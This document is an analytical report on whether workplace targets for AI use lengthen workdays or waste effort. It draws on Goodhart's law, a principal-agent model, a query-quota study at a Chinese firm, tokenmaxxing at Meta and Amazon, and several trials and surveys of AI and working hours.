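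The argument against usage targets is that they reward what is easy to count. AI tools log every use, but there is no quick way to measure the quality of a reply to a customer, so managers who have to show progress with AI reward usage. Staff then use AI more, both where it helps and where it doesn't, and eventually high usage no longer indicates good results. The unhelpful uses still take time, so people stay later to finish their ordinary work and produce no more than before.

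The step from a higher AI usage count to a longer workday is the least secure. Staff could make time for the extra AI use by doing their other work less carefully, and still go home at the usual time. They could also leave an AI program running by itself, which costs the employer money but takes hardly any of their time.

### Goodhart's law

Economists would recognise the split between usage counts and results as a case of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that when a central bank uses a statistical relationship to steer the economy, the relationship tends to break down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version people usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

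Suppose the furniture shop has no target for AI use yet. Ana opens the AI assistant twelve times a day and solves 40 customers' problems, while her colleague Ben opens it three times and solves 30. Ana's nine extra uses go with ten extra solved problems, so the manager expects Ben to solve about eight more if he uses the assistant seven more times. She sets a target of ten uses a day. Ben meets it by asking the assistant to reword finished emails, and he still solves 30 problems.

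The manager's forecast could have failed even if Ben had made an honest effort. Perhaps Ana gets the simpler emails, which are quick to resolve and also suit the assistant. Her count would then reflect the emails she gets, and Ben couldn't catch up by matching it. Usage figures from before a target are therefore a poor guide to what the target will achieve.

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much harm a target does. A target can cause some waste and still do more good than harm, so an employer needs a way to weigh the waste against the benefits.

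### The model of Holmström and Milgrom

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) provided one in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In the simplest version of their model, an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them. Here, task 1 is using AI, which software counts. Task 2 is everything that nobody counts, such as checking a draft or working out what a customer needs. The employer's record of task 1, and the employee's pay, are:

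x = t₁ + ε

w = s + αx

After allowing for effort and for the risk of an unlucky record, the job is worth this much to the employee:

s + αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t₁, t₂ | Effort on AI use and on the uncounted work |
| x | Recorded AI use |
| ε, σ² | Random error in the record, and its variance |
| w, s | Total pay, and the fixed salary |
| α | Reward for each unit of recorded AI use |
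| C(t₁, t₂) | What the effort costs the employee, in money terms |
| r | How strongly the employee dislikes risk |
| C₁, C₂ | Cost to the employee of a little more effort on task 1 or task 2 |
| C₁₁, C₂₂ | How fast C₁ and C₂ rise as the employee does more of that task |
| C₁₂ | How much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other |
| B₁, B₂ | Benefit to the employer of a little more effort on task 1 or task 2 |

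The employee adds AI use until the last bit costs her as much as it earns. The uncounted work earns her nothing extra, so she does it only up to the point where more would start to feel like a burden. (Holmström and Milgrom allow for people who do some work well without a bonus.) In symbols:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

If a higher reward leads her to increase her AI use by Δt₁, she has to adjust the uncounted work to keep C₂ at zero:

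Δt₂ = −(C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) × Δt₁

When the two tasks compete for the same time and attention, C₁₂ is positive, and more AI use means less checking and less thought. An employer who takes this into account should set the reward at:

α* = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂))

The top line is the value of extra AI use minus the value of the work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour of AI use is worth £10 to the employer, an hour of uncounted work is worth £30, and each extra hour of AI use displaces half an hour of uncounted work. The top line is then 10 − 30 × 0.5 = −5, so any reward for AI use would lose the employer money, even though the AI use itself has value.

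The bottom line of the formula helps explain why usage targets are tempting. If AI use were the whole job, B₂ and C₁₂ would be zero, and a perfectly accurate record (σ² = 0) would justify a reward equal to the full benefit, B₁. Software counts AI use almost perfectly, so a manager who considers only the accuracy of the record would conclude that AI use is ideal to reward.

Few employers pay a bonus per prompt, but a place on a ranking, a better review or the avoidance of a fine can serve as α. The model directly predicts neglected work, which doesn't necessarily mean a longer day. If Ana can skip her checks, a target lowers the quality of her replies without changing her hours. If every email has to go out and her manager samples them for mistakes, she can't cut back, and the extra AI use adds to her hours. Longer days are therefore most likely where an employer enforces both a usage target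 and its ordinary standards.

### A 60-minute target

A usage target can waste time even when the AI is useful. Suppose an employee's daily work takes 480 minutes without AI. Her first 30 minutes of AI use replace 50 minutes of other work, so she saves 20 minutes. The next 30 replace only 15, because she has already used AI on the tasks that suit it best, so she loses 15 minutes. The bottom row of the table shows the result if a third half-hour also replaces 15 minutes.

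| AI use per day | Other work replaced | Net saving | Length of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 480 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 460 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 5 minutes | 475 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 80 minutes | −10 minutes | 490 minutes |

Without a target, she would stop at 30 minutes. A 60-minute target doubles her recorded use and cuts her daily gain from 20 minutes to 5.

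An employer could easily miss the loss. At 60 minutes of AI use, she still finishes 5 minutes sooner than a colleague who uses none, so the target would look like a small success if the employer compared her with non-users. The fair comparison is with the same employee using AI as she likes, and by that standard the target adds 15 minutes to her day. Each minute of AI use past the first half-hour adds half a minute to her day, so at 70 minutes she saves no time, and beyond that her day is longer than the non-user's.

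In this example, a target could also explain only part of ActivTrak's 90-minute gap, because 60 minutes of completely useless AI time would add only 60 minutes to a day. A target of under ten minutes a day, ActivTrak's range for light users, could explain fewer than ten minutes of the gap.

AI output can also create work outside the tool, often for other people. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of interviews that the AI company Anthropic held with its customers, describes heavy users who sent the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions. Staff nicknamed such messages "Claude grenades", after Anthropic's AI model. If a message takes a minute to send and twelve recipients each spend ten minutes deciphering it, the team loses two hours while the usage metric goes up. The recipients' days could grow longer even if they never used AI. This would narrow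 the gap between users and non-users in ActivTrak's comparison, so the logs would understate the extra work.

### Two hundred queries a month

Gong and colleagues studied a company that makes medical devices in China. On 1 March 2025 it opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production. Before a hospital visit, a salesperson could use it to prepare a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60. In the first month only 14.8% of employees tried it.

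On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of them to submit at least 200 queries a month, or about nine per working day. Anyone who fell short would get a formal warning the first time and, if it kept happening, a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

Most employers see only the totals, but Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query. They counted a query as low-quality if it exactly repeated one that the same employee had sent earlier that month, or if a language model classified it as personal or off-task. The model's classifications agreed closely with those of three human annotators on a sample of 1,000 queries. Repeats with even one word changed didn't count as exact, so the true share of low-quality queries may be higher.

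| Pattern among employees who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the target | 12% | 11% |
| More than a tenth above the target | 5% | 25% |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 31% | 18% |

Under the 200-query target, employees also left much of their use until the deadline. Each of the last working days accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for a day in the first half of the month. People who used the assistant only when a task called for it would have had no reason to stop at 200 or hurry at the end of the month. Still, 69% of the queries were new and related to work, so the target did not produce only waste.

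In July 2025, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters halved the target. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight more followed by December, and fifteen kept enforcing the old target. This gave Gong and colleagues something close to an experiment. They compared how employees changed after their branch switched with how employees changed over the same months in branches still on 200:

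Outcome = employee effect + month effect + β × lower target + error

The employee effect removes lasting differences between people, and the month effect removes anything that affected the whole company at once. "Lower target" is 1 once a branch has switched to the lower target and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of switching.

Employees sent about 29 fewer queries a month under the lower target, a fall of 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29. Useful queries fell by fewer than three a month, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Queries with the top score for relevance to work rose by 11.5 a month. Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff, the only group with individual results.

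Branches did not switch at random, and those that switched had averaged 88 queries per employee beforehand, against 67 in those that never did. Gong and colleagues found that this difference could be due to chance, but a test on 42 branches can easily miss a real difference. More reassuringly, the two groups followed similar trends before the change. The sales figure is less precise than the others because it comes from eight branches, and its margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 14%.

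The 7% sales gain is also hard to explain by saved time alone. For a salesperson who works 170 hours a month, 7% is about 12 hours, so each of the 29 missing queries would have had to take about 25 minutes. A junk query probably takes one or two. Part of the gain may have come from better use of the assistant, or from the end of the monthly rush if it had been interfering with closing deals. Gong and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

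The study is good evidence that a target can inflate a count without adding useful work, and fair evidence that an excessive target can reduce output. It provides no direct evidence about longer workdays because the company's data did not include working hours.

### Token rankings at Meta and Amazon

Technology companies often measure AI use in tokens, the units of text that AI providers count and bill for. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, often to look productive on a ranking. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies were using up tokens on purpose because they treated usage metrics as targets.

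Meta's head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 reviews, according to Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026). The phrase refers to results, but an employee who can't easily prove impact can still point to heavy AI use. An employee then built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used about 281 billion, which would cost about $1.4 million at list prices, though Meta has not disclosed what it paid.

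That is over 9 billion tokens a day, tens of thousands of times more than anyone could read in a working day. Most of it must have come from AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Employees have to spend time to meet a target set in queries or minutes, but they can climb a token ranking mostly by spending their employer's money. Tokenmaxxing is therefore stronger evidence of waste than of overwork.

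Huxiu reported that Meta's ranking closed two days after it became public. Closing it did not by itself remove "AI-driven impact" from the reviews. Huxiu also reported that 26 employees had sued Meta, alleging that it considered token use and AI activity when choosing whom to lay off in May. They said that the count continued during medical and parental leave, which lowered their scores.

Amazon had a formal target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, and it tracked tokens on internal leaderboards. Some employees had MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, do unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Amazon told staff that the figures would not affect their reviews, but several did not believe it, according to the newsletter Savvymonk. If so, the figures acted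 as a usage target in practice, whether or not Amazon wanted them to. In May, an analyst quoted in Roytburg's (2026) *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* warned that the practice might turn AI use into a game.

The 80% target probably caused little of the damage, since a developer could meet it by using AI once a week. A ranking sets no limit on use, because somebody can always overtake the leader. At the medical-device company, 95% of active users stopped at or below 220 queries, so its fixed target at least limited the waste.

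Later that month Amazon shut down KiroRank, a leaderboard that employees had created. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, as quoted in HR Brew's *Amazon cautions employees against tokenmaxxing as companies grapple with growing AI costs*. The Miami Herald reported, citing another outlet, that Amazon had moved to "normalised deployments", a count of AI-assisted code that reaches users.

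In October, Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers. According to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026), the company called token consumption, adoption rates and the volume of code changes "deeply flawed" measures. It also described cases where an engineer's work does not benefit from AI as "a finding, not a failing". This matters more than the warning about tokens because it gives staff permission to score low. Amazon still counts usage, however, as Tilo (2026) notes in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. It told managers that usage can accompany useful output, and told them to check whether teams with high use deliver more.

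Companies seem to have ended the rankings as much because of cost as because of theory. By July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) described employers whose AI bills were rising without a similar rise in productivity. Uber reportedly spent its annual budget for Anthropic's coding tool by April, though Tech Times UK points out that overspending doesn't show the money was wasted.

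### Monitoring and hidden savings

According to a TechRadar headline on 28 November, Anthropic warned that leaders who push AI can make workers "feel watched". The article, *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026), followed Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a report on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its AI model, Claude. The companies were not a random sample, and Anthropic has an interest in how they fare.

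The passage on monitoring, which Heil (2026) quotes at length in *Can My Boss See This?*, is about employers who use AI to watch staff and contains little about employers who count AI use. A supervisor began each day with an AI report on the speed and error rate of everyone in a team of twelve, and could ask any of them about a slow hour. One executive spoke of a "panopticon effect", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. At another firm, an outdated AI model scored customer-service conversations, and managers did not take the scores seriously.

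Usage targets require similar records, so they can raise the same fear. Anthropic sells to employers who want such records. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, reported on its new monitoring product earlier that month. Heil, who runs workshops on Microsoft Copilot, suspects that people who may be watched choose safer prompts and try fewer things. If this impression from workshops is right, a closely monitored target discourages the experiments it is meant to encourage.

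The interviews also show another reason high AI use may not raise output. One executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the saved ten hours a week walking their dogs. Five of the companies had dismissed people who firmly resisted AI, according to Huxiu. An employee in such a company has good reason both to be seen using AI and to hide the time it saves her. Her employer would see high use and flat output and might conclude that AI doesn't work, even though it is saving her time that she keeps for herself.

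### The case for targets

People often have to practise with a tool before it helps them, and many never start. The best example is the medical-device company, where 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant after a month of free access. A month after the order, 46% had, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The order applied everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, and some of these people would have tried a new tool anyway. But 31% of the workforce started in April alone, which is hard to explain by curiosity.

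Suppose that four employees each spend 10 minutes a day for 20 working days learning to use AI, a total of 800 minutes. Afterwards it saves one of them 20 minutes a day but never helps the other three. If those three can then stop using it, the team regains the 800 minutes in another 40 working days, so a month-long target is worth setting. If the target stays in force, the three keep losing a total of 30 minutes a day, which is more than their colleague saves, and the team never regains the time.

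Holmström and Milgrom's model similarly implies that when practice with AI makes the rest of the job easier (C₁₂ is negative), the employer should reward AI use more than its direct benefit would justify. With the earlier values of £10 and £30, and 12 extra minutes of good uncounted work for each hour of AI use, the top line becomes 10 + 30 × 0.2 = 16. Early practice may well have this effect, but repeatedly rewording a finished email does not.

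AI use can also be an early sign of gains that do not yet show in a company's accounts. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Following the same people removes much of the selection problem in ActivTrak's comparison, although staff may take up a tool just when their workload grows. The data come from a company that makes the tools and whose staff are unusually good at using them. They also do not show that a target for AI use would have had the same effect as adoption.

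Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Beyond some point, more AI use only produces text that nobody has time to read.

The defence of targets therefore holds best where few people have tried a tool that suits their work, and where the employer sets a low target, looks at what people use the tool for, and drops the target once they have learnt to use it. People also need to be able to report, without being penalised, that AI didn't help them. The defence is weaker in offices where nearly everyone already uses AI. ActivTrak put adoption at 80% in its 2026 workplace report, so a target at a typical customer would mostly push existing users to use AI more. An employer who wants an early sign of progress can monitor usage without rewarding it, as long as staff believe that the employer is only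 monitoring it.

ActivTrak could use its own logs to identify some of the companies that set AI-use targets. Employees with a quota tend to stop just above it and to catch up at the end of the month, and both patterns show up in daily records of AI use. The October sample is too small for this, with about 20 people per company. If 12% of them had the same usage figure, that would be only about two people, compared with about 14 in ActivTrak's larger sample from mid-2026, which has about 120 people per company. ActivTrak could then compare workday spans at companies that show these patterns with spans at companies that don't.

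## Studies over time and randomised trials: hours and output

Selection is less of a problem in studies that follow people over time, and the least in randomised trials. Researchers have used both to examine AI and working hours, but each study leaves something out, usually the length of the working day or the output.

### Before and after adoption at ActivTrak's customers

For its workplace report, ActivTrak (2026) compared the activity of 10,584 employees at 376 companies in the 180 days before they started using AI and the 180 days after. Time in email rose by 104%, in chat and messaging by 145%, and in business management tools by 94%. Time rose in every category of work, by between 27% and 346%. ActivTrak called the data "unambiguous" and concluded that AI does not reduce workloads.

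The extra time came after the adoption, as a causal explanation requires, but the increases are too large to describe an ordinary working day. If every kind of work took at least 27% longer, the report's average of 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time would rise to at least about 8 hours 23 minutes, and far higher if email, messaging and business tools all roughly doubled. Across all employees, productive time rose by only 19 minutes between 2023 and 2025. ActivTrak also lists a rise of just 5% in collaboration time, which it defines as time in meeting software, chat and messaging. Chat can't have risen by 145% and collaboration by 5% on the same scale unless meetings fell sharply, and no category fell.

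One possible explanation is that the percentages compare totals for each 180-day period, and many people have no data for part of the first. An employee who joins a company 90 days before she first uses a chatbot has 90 days of email in the first period and 180 in the second. Her total doubles even though she spends the same time on email each day. This is a guess, because ActivTrak's note on its method gives little more than the number of people and companies.

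Even with complete data, researchers would need a control group of similar people who did not take up AI in those months, because work was changing for everyone. Collaboration time rose 34% from 2023 to 2025 across ActivTrak's customers as a whole. Researchers usually subtract the control group's change from the other group's, as Gong and colleagues did using the branches that kept the 200-query target as the control.

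If an adopter's time in email goes from 40 minutes a day to 60, and a colleague in the same job who never used AI goes from 40 to 55, the estimated effect of AI is 5 minutes instead of 20. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two people's email time would have changed by the same amount without AI. That is easier to believe if it had moved in parallel before the adopter started using AI.

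ActivTrak did compare AI users with non-users on one measure, focused time. The report's press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), says users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day, or 9%, while non-users' barely changed. The comparison makes this better evidence of an effect, though the two groups may have had different jobs, and their membership changed as more people took up AI. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, linked AI to a different 9% fall, in the average focus session across all employees, from 14 minutes 23 seconds to 13 minutes 7 seconds. ActivTrak has presumably changed how it measures sessions, since its October analysis put heavy users' at 37.8 minutes. Burleigh also presented the increases in email and messaging as time that AI had added.

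The 2% fall in the average workday in the same workplace report does not directly contradict the before-and-after figures. The average covers all employees, whether or not they use AI, and people can fit more work into a shorter day by taking fewer breaks. But ActivTrak published only the adopters' time in applications, not the length of their workdays, so its comparison is not evidence that their days got longer.

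Altemus, whose mid-2026 analysis found shorter spans among the deepest AI users, also found that AI users' 17-minute lead in productive time held steady over three quarters. Altemus took this as proof of a lasting gain, but selection would produce the same pattern. If AI users tend to have jobs with 17 more minutes of screen work, the gap will stay at 17 minutes however good the tools become. If AI were causing the gap, it should probably have grown, since the most advanced group of users expanded by 36% in a single quarter.

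That expansion also makes the group's average span hard to interpret. The group grew from 1,739 people to 2,369, and about 70% of its members stay from one quarter to the next, so roughly 1,220 of the 2,369 were already members and almost half were new. Comparing the newcomers' spans before and after they joined would be more informative than the group average.

### Work intensification at one technology company

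*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), an article in Harvard Business Review, offers one explanation of why a person with a faster tool would work longer, which activity logs do not show. Ranganathan and Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. In an interview with Counts, Ye described attending meetings, watching how people moved between tasks, and holding more than 40 interviews about work that employees now attempted but would not have tried before.

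They found work intensification, meaning more tasks, a faster pace or longer hours in the same job. Employees took on work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have started. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling the natural pauses in the day. They also worked on several tasks at once, such as reviewing code while AI agents ran in the background. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, quoted a passage on people reviving long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle them", and he too found the productivity boost exhausting.

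The evening prompts could have a large effect on ActivTrak's figures without adding much to anyone's workload. Someone who works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. might open the work laptop at 9 p.m. one evening a week and spend a few minutes on a single prompt. That day's span would rise from 8 hours to 12, and the average daily span for the week would rise by 48 minutes. This increase alone would match the low end of the gap between AI users and non-users in ActivTrak's October analysis.

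Ye also explained how the extra work could become permanent. People who can do more produce more, others come to expect it, and work first taken on out of enthusiasm becomes the standard for the job. Employees described a sense of momentum while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to switch off.

The evidence that AI came before the longer hours comes mainly from employees' memories and what the researchers saw once the tools were in use. Observation and interviews don't measure hours before and after, and the study had no comparison company without AI. The effect may also depend on the kind of work. A software firm always has another feature to build, whereas a payroll clerk with 300 payslips to send has less to add when the payslips take less time.

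The article's summary describes a surge in productivity alongside fatigue and unsustainable hours. The study supports only part of the case against usage targets, because people worked more, often on their own initiative, but also seem to have got more done.

### Time diaries in the United States

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers ask people to account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. Work time measured this way includes unpaid work at home and excludes a school run between two spells of work, so it is closer to hours worked than to the span of the workday.

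Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by how much generative AI could help with their tasks. They then compared working hours in 2022 with those in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT:

Weekly hours = β × (exposure rank × year 2023) + personal characteristics + occupation, industry, state and calendar effects + error

"Year 2023" is 1 in 2023 and 0 in 2022, so β is the extra change in hours for each step up the ranking. It came out at 0.075. Between an occupation at rank 25 and one at rank 75, the difference is:

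0.075 × 50 = 3.75 hours a week

The increase in working time is about 11% of the average working week in the sample, and people in the more exposed occupations lost almost as much leisure. Spread over five days, the extra work is 45 minutes a day, which looks very close to ActivTrak's lower figure.

The resemblance may be a coincidence, because Jiang and colleagues measured which jobs AI could help with and had no data on who used it. They cite a McKinsey survey in which 33% of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023. Even if everyone in the exposed jobs at those organisations used it and nobody in the other jobs did, each user would have had to work more than 11 extra hours a week to produce a difference of 3.75 hours, which is hard to believe. Either something else lengthened hours in these occupations in 2023, or AI also affected people who did not use it, for instance by raising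 what employers and customers expected of them.

The survey also covers different people each year, and the comparison includes only one year on each side of ChatGPT's release, so it can't reveal an earlier trend, though there are signs of one. Jiang and colleagues found that from 2004 to 2023, the same increase in exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about 1.15 more when they compared each occupation with itself over time. Hours and AI exposure were therefore rising together long before ChatGPT's release.

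The diaries don't record output. Jiang and colleagues used hourly wages as a proxy for productivity and found that wages were 0.34% higher per rank in occupations where AI complements human work. In their account, people work longer because an hour of their work has become more valuable. This is close to Mauch's explanation that people who gain some productivity want more.

They found that monitoring had a separate effect. After the move to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in occupations where AI made it easier to direct and evaluate staff. ActivTrak's customers monitor both AI users and non-users, so monitoring would not explain a gap between the two groups, but it might lengthen both groups' workdays.

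### Recorded hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey from late 2024 to identify which workers in Denmark used AI. The survey covered 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations including accounting, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

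Their results on pay are a clear case of selection. AI users whose employers encouraged them to use it earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed. Someone comparing the two groups at a single date might have attributed it to AI. After subtracting the earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found effects close to zero on both pay and recorded hours. Their margins of error rule out average effects larger than 2%. In a 37-hour week, the Danish standard, 2% is 44 minutes, or about 9 minutes a day. The results were no different for daily chatbot users.

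Employer encouragement made a large difference to chatbot use. Where employers encouraged it, 76% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 18% used one daily, compared with 41% and 7% where employers did nothing. Encouragement was not associated with longer recorded hours. However, it is much milder pressure than a ranking or a fine, and an employee who sees no benefit can ignore it.

The main weakness of the Danish data for studying overwork is that the hours come from records compiled by the tax authorities, which may miss unpaid work. A salaried lawyer who starts answering emails until ten at night, unpaid, may have the same recorded hours as before. The data are therefore strong evidence against an increase in paid hours but weaker evidence about unpaid work in the evenings.

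Workloads can also grow while hours stay the same. In the survey, 85% of users said they put the time AI saved them into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average saving at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Filling that hour with other tasks would modestly intensify work without lengthening the week. Humlum and Vestergaard did not have data on what people produced in that hour.

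*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), by Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh, reports a mid-2025 survey of 5,512 South Korean workers. Recent AI users estimated that the tools had cut their working time, excluding breaks, by 3.8% on average, or about 90 minutes in a 40-hour week, though around half reported almost no change. There was almost no relationship between the time people saved and the change in their output, with a correlation of 0.008, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

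Suh and Oh concluded that people mostly took the time they saved as leisure at work. This resembles the hidden savings in Anthropic's interviews, and it would leave workday spans unchanged. However, workers estimated both their time and their output themselves, and people who misremember one may also misremember the other.

### Copilot by lottery

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it assigns the tool at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the email, meeting and document programs they already used. Microsoft's logs recorded both groups' activity for six months, and for several months beforehand.

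| Measure per week | Average before | Effect of receiving Copilot | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in email | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | −3.56 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.19 hours | −0.30 hours | −0.83 hours |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.22 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Word | 1.63 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |

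The third column is the plain result of the lottery. It averages over everyone who received Copilot, including the 10% who never opened it. To estimate the effect on regular users, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues in effect scaled up the result by the share of people whom the lottery had turned into regular users. The published figures imply a share of about 36%:

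−1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ −3.6 hours

This assumes that Copilot made no difference to people who used it less often. If it saved them time too, the figure for regular users is too high. The third column doesn't depend on that assumption.

Time in email fell by 11% among people who received Copilot in the trial, whereas ActivTrak found that it doubled after people adopted AI. The trial is much stronger evidence of cause because its control group worked at the same firms over the same months. The tools also differ, since Copilot is built into the inbox and many of ActivTrak's adopters will have used ChatGPT in a browser.

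Staff with Copilot in the trial also spent 18 minutes less a week on email outside working hours. In ActivTrak's October analysis, by contrast, heavy AI users did 18 minutes more after-hours work a day than non-users. The two figures do not directly conflict, because the trial figure covers only email and staff could have done other work in the evening.

Dillon and colleagues had only rough measures of output, and these stayed flat. People replied to about as many email conversations as before and completed about as many documents. The published results don't cover how people used the hour and a quarter they saved on email each week. They may have gone home earlier, worked in programs the study didn't track, or taken a break. Microsoft's logs include the time of each action, so the time between the first and last action of the day would have given at least a rough measure of the workday's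 length.

Averages can also hide differences between employers. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), found that Copilot significantly reduced time in meetings at some firms and significantly increased it at an equal number. How a firm works seems to determine whether its people use a tool like this to shorten meetings or to hold more of them.

The trial tested the first version of Copilot, before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves. Participants could ignore Copilot, and the typical participant had one close colleague with access. The result is good evidence about voluntary use of an early assistant, but it can't show what happens when an employer requires everyone to use a much stronger one.

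### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI speeds up individual tasks. In a trial from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, according to METR's later summary (2026). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

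A mistake of this size could lengthen the working day, though METR did not measure the length of anyone's day. For example, a developer who thinks AI cuts the time for each task by 20% might accept tasks that would take 10 hours without it, expecting to finish in 8. If AI makes them take 19% longer instead, she needs 11.9 hours. She works late and blames the amount of work, because she believes the tool is helping. A manager with the same belief would make the same mistake when planning a whole team's work.

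These results apply to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on over 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both include the possibility of no effect.

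METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, which would tend to be those where AI helps most. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its figures understate the speedup.

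The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects developers at the end of 2026. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is more worrying for other research, including the Korean estimates, because it means people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. Other studies are also likely to have METR's trouble with recruitment, because people willing to work without AI are becoming less typical, much like the non-users in ActivTrak's comparison.

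### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies newer tools at a business software company. It isn't randomised, but it follows the same people for more than two years. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it joins the product. Because the target was for output, staff could not meet it just by using AI more.

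He and colleagues had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and estimated the effects from the 564 who were active for at least three months. They again used difference-in-differences, and their control group was developers whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could separate its effects from those of events that affected the whole company at once.

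The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise occurred among all developers, whether or not they used AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI and kept rising as they used it more.

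The extra output did not come mainly from longer hours. Developers were active 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests per active day rose from about 1.5 to 2.9. Work also spread somewhat into evenings and weekends, with the share of activity outside normal hours rising from 7% to 11%. If total activity grew as fast as pull requests, off-hours activity roughly tripled. Some of that activity may be agents finishing jobs that developers started in the afternoon.

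The estimate of 1.46 is less certain than it looks, because developers chose when to start using the tools and may have done so when they had a lot of code to write. When He and colleagues used two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, the gain shrank to between 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, spending $856 per developer on the main one in April 2026, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

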